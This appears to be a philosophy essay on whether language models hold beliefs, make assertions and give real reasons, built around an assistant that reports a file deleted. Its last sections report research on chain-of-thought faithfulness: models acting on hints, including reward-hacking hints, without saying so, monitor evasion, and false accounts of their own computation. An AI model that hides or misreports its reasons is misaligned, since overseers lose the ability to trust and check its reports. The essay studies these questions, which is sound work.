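Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that people have a position in a practice that language models lack. He describes conversation with a model as one-sided because only the human enforces standards of correctness, only humans are accountable for what comes of the exchange, and an output has no standing until a human takes it up. He holds that these conditions do not depend on how capable the model is. "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion", he writes, because being a participant is a standing that others confer, not an ability that a test could detect.

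This explains why fluent conversation does not by itself make a model a speaker. However, the first condition is less one-sided than it sounds. When the assistant objects to Ruth's total, she decides whether to accept the objection, but Ben also decided for himself whether to accept Ana's claim about the bear. In Brandom's account, every scorekeeper keeps a separate record. The asymmetry between Ruth and the assistant must therefore be that the assistant keeps no record, and its objection is at least some evidence that it keeps one. Fenoglio would call the objection a candidate move whose standing Ruth determines.

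If people confer standing, they could presumably confer it on a machine. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might do so. Suppose institutions gave assistants accounts from which to pay for mistakes, and a procedure for contesting complaints. An assistant might then have commitments that it lacked the day before, although nothing inside it had changed. A community's practice can plausibly fix a status this way, as it does when it makes someone a juror or the owner of a house. It is much less plausible that the same reform would give the assistant a belief about Ruth's file.

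Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, looks at one exchange with a Claude Sonnet model from November 2025. Asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, the model said that these companions can give "genuine comfort" to lonely people and that regulation would be better than a ban. Muhammad first asked it to reconsider the question in harsher terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". It agreed that these were serious concerns, and compared AI companions to social media and dating apps, which governments regulate without banning. Muhammad objects that it did not explain why such exploitation should call only for regulation.

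In the second challenge, the model was told to assume that long-term studies show these products make users more withdrawn and damage their mental health. It wrote that this conflicted with its earlier claim and that a ban would become more defensible if the data showed severe and widespread harm. But it never wrote that its claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that it described how someone ought to revise a view without revising its own.

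This reading is careful, but the model's caution can be interpreted differently. The studies were hypothetical. A person who had never heard of them could reasonably say what would follow from them without accepting that they existed, and a good scorekeeper should not undertake a commitment she is not entitled to. A fairer test would be to show an assistant that a file it said was deleted is still there, since it would then have no reason to speak hypothetically. Muhammad acknowledges that the original test is narrow and that many people would do no better. The reply to the second point is that others can hold a person to what she said long after the conversation ends, so the argument again depends on memory and standing.

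### A verdict that depends on the framework

Leighton thinks people can agree about much of this without first settling what meaning requires. Proponents of different theories of language accept that models take up what others say, repair misunderstandings and respond to correction. They disagree about what else a speaker needs, such as intentions to communicate, causal contact with the world or an evolved function. Leighton would add one of these requirements only when it helps answer a particular question.

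On this approach, models are "norm-sensitive" because they adjust to norms, but not "norm-responsible", because they do not recognise norms as binding on themselves. The assistant's claim about the file can play a part in reasoning. It rules out "The file is still in the archive", and Ruth may rely on it to work out how much space she has. Leighton calls such outputs "commitment-apt", meaning that they can serve as commitments in a conversation though the commitments belong to people.

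This explains well how Ruth can reason with the assistant's sentences, but it is less neutral about the assistant itself. Leighton assumes that models have no beliefs or intentions, and says that most parties to the debate accept this. Cappelen and Dever do not, and other philosophers think the question is open. The distinction between sensitivity and responsibility may be conceptual, as Leighton says, but which side a system falls on also depends on what the system is like.

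### Who answers for the claim

If the assistant cannot be held responsible for saying that the file was deleted, a person or an organisation may have to be. Leighton holds developers responsible for how they trained the model and for disclosing its known limits, the organisations that deploy it for where they use it and what safeguards they provide, and users for how far they rely on it. Schlangen assigns more responsibility to the deploying organisations, which he thinks must take on the "commitments" their systems appear to make.

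In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. A British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this suggestion and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

It doesn't follow that the airline asserted what the chatbot wrote. Sambrotta considers "proxy assertion", in which a machine speaks for somebody as a press officer speaks for a minister. He rejects it for ordinary chatbots because there is usually no identifiable person or body for them to speak for. An airline's chatbot fits the idea better than most, since it answers questions about the airline's own fares. But nobody at the company that made Ruth's assistant has any view about her budget file. That company may owe her a system that checks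 before it reports, but it has not told her anything about the file.

So someone can be responsible for a claim they never made. We can show that a company must pay for the assistant's mistakes without settling whether the assistant was mistaken about the file in the way the jay was about the nut.

### Beliefs read from behaviour

Cappelen and Dever start from the observation that ChatGPT answers users' questions. They argue that answering a question involves understanding it, and that understanding brings other states with it, including beliefs and goals. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe this as a direct argument for beliefs and desires from the model's ability to answer questions and make suggestions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes Cappelen and Dever's thesis that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, "on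 par with humans". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that the thesis is neutral about consciousness.

Cappelen and Dever think a theory of language models should begin with ordinary observations like Ruth's remark. They deny that the remark is loose talk or pretence. They also deny that research on a network's internal mechanisms can reveal its mental states. A sceptic cannot refute them just by listing a model's errors, because that would be committing what they call the performance-existence fallacy. Children also make things up and walk away from conversations, but nobody concludes from this that they have no minds.

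They are right that errors do not show that a system lacks a mind, but errors can still bear on which beliefs it has. If the assistant said that the file was gone whenever Ruth used the word "old", and offered to open it whenever she didn't, saying that it believed the file was deleted would give us little help in predicting its behaviour. The sceptic can also dispute the starting point, accepting that text appeared on the screen in response to the question but not that the assistant answered it in the sense that requires understanding.

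Dennett's intentional stance has a weaker initial requirement. Ruth can treat the assistant as a believer if doing so reliably predicts what it will do, such as omitting the file from a list or telling her colleague that it is gone. However, she could make the same predictions by supposing it believes only that the file was described as deleted in the conversation. The conversation usually matches what is in the folder, just as the smell of nuts usually coincided with food for the jay.

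### Beliefs read from inside the network

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes looking for beliefs with the help of a system's internal workings. Researchers who find that the ideas of killing and of humans are active in a network still do not know whether it represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". They also need to know whether it treats what it represents as a goal, as a fact or as a supposition. Chalmers would like a "thought log" that lists these attitudes over time, with entries such as

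Goal: free up space on the disk.

Judgement (credence 0.95): the budget file was deleted.

A credence is a degree of belief, so 0.95 means the system treats the claim as 95% likely. Chalmers compares the project to one that David Lewis described in 1974. Lewis imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, desires and means. Davidson had allowed his interpreter only Karl's behaviour. The interpreter of an artificial network can start from the computational facts, including the network's structure, internal activity and training history, and from relevant facts about its surroundings. People can know these facts far more completely than the equivalent facts about a brain.

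She then needs a theory that derives content from these facts. Chalmers thinks most theories rely on two kinds of principle. Under information principles, a state's content depends on what causes it, so a state that reliably occurs when a file is gone may represent that the file is gone. Under use principles, content depends on what the state does, such as stopping the assistant from trying to open the file. Neither kind seems sufficient, because information principles work less well for abstract matters such as democracy, and use principles often leave content indeterminate.

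Goldstein and Levinstein apply this approach to a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. The network received lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3, but no board or rules. Li's team then trained a probe, a small separate program, to identify from the network's internal activity whether each square held a black piece, a white piece or none. The probe's error rate was only 1.7%. Chalmers adds that this is more than a correlation, because when researchers altered the activity so that the probe's output for a square changed from black to white, the network's moves changed to suit a white piece there.

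The intervention is good evidence that the network uses a record of the board. It doesn't fully settle what the record is about, since the position of the pieces follows from the list of moves, and a critic could call the record a summary of that list. But the record is organised square by square, and the network uses it to choose moves as a player would use a board. Describing it in terms of the board is therefore more useful, and perhaps better for the reason Bennett gave when he allowed talk of what animals believe.

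Another experiment gives weaker evidence of belief. Researchers found activity in a language model that seemed crucial to completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After they edited the model to say "Rome", it also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. However, Chalmers reports that the input "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed the tower was in Rome would normally connect the two in both directions, so the edit may have changed something narrower than a belief.

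Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from theories of representation. A system's states should carry information about the world, help to cause its behaviour, and have a structure that mirrors what they represent. The system should also reason with these states in recognisable ways, and a process of selection should have produced them. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions and so have robust internal representations. They are more cautious about belief, because believing also requires stable dispositions to act. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they can carry out plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not think the evidence is decisive.

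The last condition affects whether a state is about the file. If training selected the state only because it helped to predict text, a teleosemanticist might say that it is about text. But developers can also train assistants on tasks where a program checks the files afterwards and gives no credit for falsely reporting that a file is gone. Selection would then favour states that match the folder, which would strengthen the claim that they are about files.

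*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) gives four criteria for counting an internal representation as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The state in Ruth's assistant would be accurate if it usually matched the facts in simple cases where the assistant had good evidence. It would not be coherent if it also represented the file as still existing. It would be uniform if the network marked claims about files and claims about capital cities as true in the same way. To test for use, someone could alter the state and see whether the assistant then tried to open the file.

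Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no single criterion is enough. In earlier work, they found that probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true could fail when the sentence was negated. Such a probe may be accurate on its original examples because it detects a feature that merely correlates with truth in those examples.

The accuracy criterion also relies on the interpreter's own judgement. To calibrate a probe, she needs sentences she already accepts as true, and she assumes that the model registers most of them correctly. Davidson's interpreter made a similar assumption about the people he interpreted. This assumption helps her find the state, but a state that passes the other tests would affect the assistant in the same way even if she had never looked for it.

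The views differ over what Ruth and her colleague should examine.

| View | What fixes or reveals the content | What would support "It believes the file was deleted" |
|---|---|---|
| Fenoglio | Human practice; there is no content on the model's side | Nothing the assistant does; its sentence counts as a claim only in human hands |
| Leighton | The part the output plays in people's reasoning | Nothing yet, though the sentence itself rules out "The file is still there" |
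| Dennett | Behaviour | The ascription predicts what the assistant will say and do about the file |
| Cappelen and Dever | Behaviour, described in everyday terms | It answers questions about the file and acts on the answers |
| Chalmers | Both, since information and use link inner states to the world | A state that deletions bring about and that guides what it does next |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Both inner representations and dispositions to act | Such a state, together with stable plans that depend on it |
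| Herrmann and Levinstein | Inner structure, tested partly by its effect on behaviour | A state that is accurate, coherent, uniform and in use |

One could test this by giving the assistant a list of Ruth's files that includes the budget, while leaving its earlier report in the conversation. If it stops saying that the file is gone and opens it, its state responds to evidence about the folder and not merely to the word "deleted". People also learn about a folder from what appears on a screen, and we don't conclude that their beliefs are about screens. So the fact that the list is also text doesn't show that the assistant tracks only text.

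The question is easier for some assistants because they keep their records in English. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which combine a language model with written records of what they have observed and planned. It argues that these agents have beliefs and desires on Jerry Fodor's theory, which requires states that have content and cause behaviour, and on theories that define belief by dispositions. It acknowledges that a philosopher who requires an internal organisation like ours may disagree.

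Suppose Ruth's assistant stores the note "Budget file deleted" and reads it before each task. English speakers settle what the note means, so a social practice helps fix the content of something inside the system. But whether the note records a belief depends on how the assistant uses it. If the assistant responded to every note containing "deleted" by opening the file from the backup, the note would still mean that the file was deleted, but it would be a poor guide to what the assistant believed.

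### Whether the stated reason produced the answer

Ruth asks the assistant why it said the file was gone, and it replies that the command returned no error. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text may not show why they answered as they did.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. One hint said that a professor favoured the answer, and another included the answer in data attached to the question. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had probably caused the change, and the researchers adjusted for changes that would have happened by chance. They then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet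 mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

They also trained models in settings where a hint revealed which wrong answer would earn a reward. The models learned to give the rewarded answer in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned the hint in under 2%. These models date from early 2025, and the rates may not hold for later ones.

A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down if the hint gives the answer away. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) instead used hints that required calculation. The models had to work through these hints in their written reasoning, which revealed that they were using them. Written reasoning is therefore a better guide to how a model reached its answer when the model could not have reached it without writing. Even then, a model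 can leave out why it chose to work on the hint.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a stated reason with a mechanism more directly. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. The researchers traced two processes behind the answer, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. It described the method people write down when they explain addition rather than the processes the researchers had found.

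Other experiments test whether models can report on their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the pattern of activity for a known concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models, detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, even with the most favourable settings. Fenoglio describes the result as a limited form of introspective awareness that is highly unreliable and depends on context.

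One of Lindsey's experiments bears on whether a model can recognize what it has said as its own. He inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. If he had also inserted the matching concept into its earlier internal activity, it was more likely to accept the word as intended, and might make up an explanation. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on the text. Leighton required a system to identify earlier reasoning as its own, and the model showed a limited, easily fooled version of that ability.

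Fenoglio replies that such findings concern only causes, and that a system might report accurately on its own states without being answerable for its reports. He is right about that, but accurate reports would still matter to someone who wants to know what caused the assistant's answer.

### Two things "its reason" can mean

When Ruth asks for the assistant's reason, she may want to know what caused it to say that the file was gone. Davidson defended this causal sense of a reason. In this sense, an explanation is false if the reason it gives doesn't match the process that produced the answer. A model that chose an answer because of a hint but cited a fact about chemistry has misreported its reason, even if the fact is true and supports the answer. In Chalmers's terms, a log of the model's reasons should list the hint, because the hint played a substantial part in producing the answer.

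But Ruth may only want to know what can be said for the claim. Ana could defend her cry of "bear" by mentioning the hind legs even if a nightmare had prompted it. Similarly, carrying the 1 justifies the answer 95, and a pupil could use it to check the sum. If giving a reason means undertaking to defend a claim in a certain way, the model's explanation can serve as a reason even though it describes a process that never took place. It would count against the explanation if the model explained carrying correctly and then rejected the same step in the next sum, because the model would not be treating its explanation as a commitment.

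The two senses are connected in practice. Ben trusted Ana partly because he thought she was a reliable observer. Someone who learns that a model's answer came from a hint has to ask how reliable the hint was, and may stop trusting the answer by default. If the chemistry is sound, it still supports the answer, but she now has to check it herself.

The causal sense also matters when Ruth wants to predict what the assistant will do next. The assistant's stated reason for saying the file was deleted was that the command returned no error. Ruth can test this by running a deletion that returns an error. If the assistant again reports that the file was deleted, the absence of an error probably did not lead it to say so the first time. The absence of an error is also weak evidence that the file was deleted, since a command that removes only a shortcut returns no error either.
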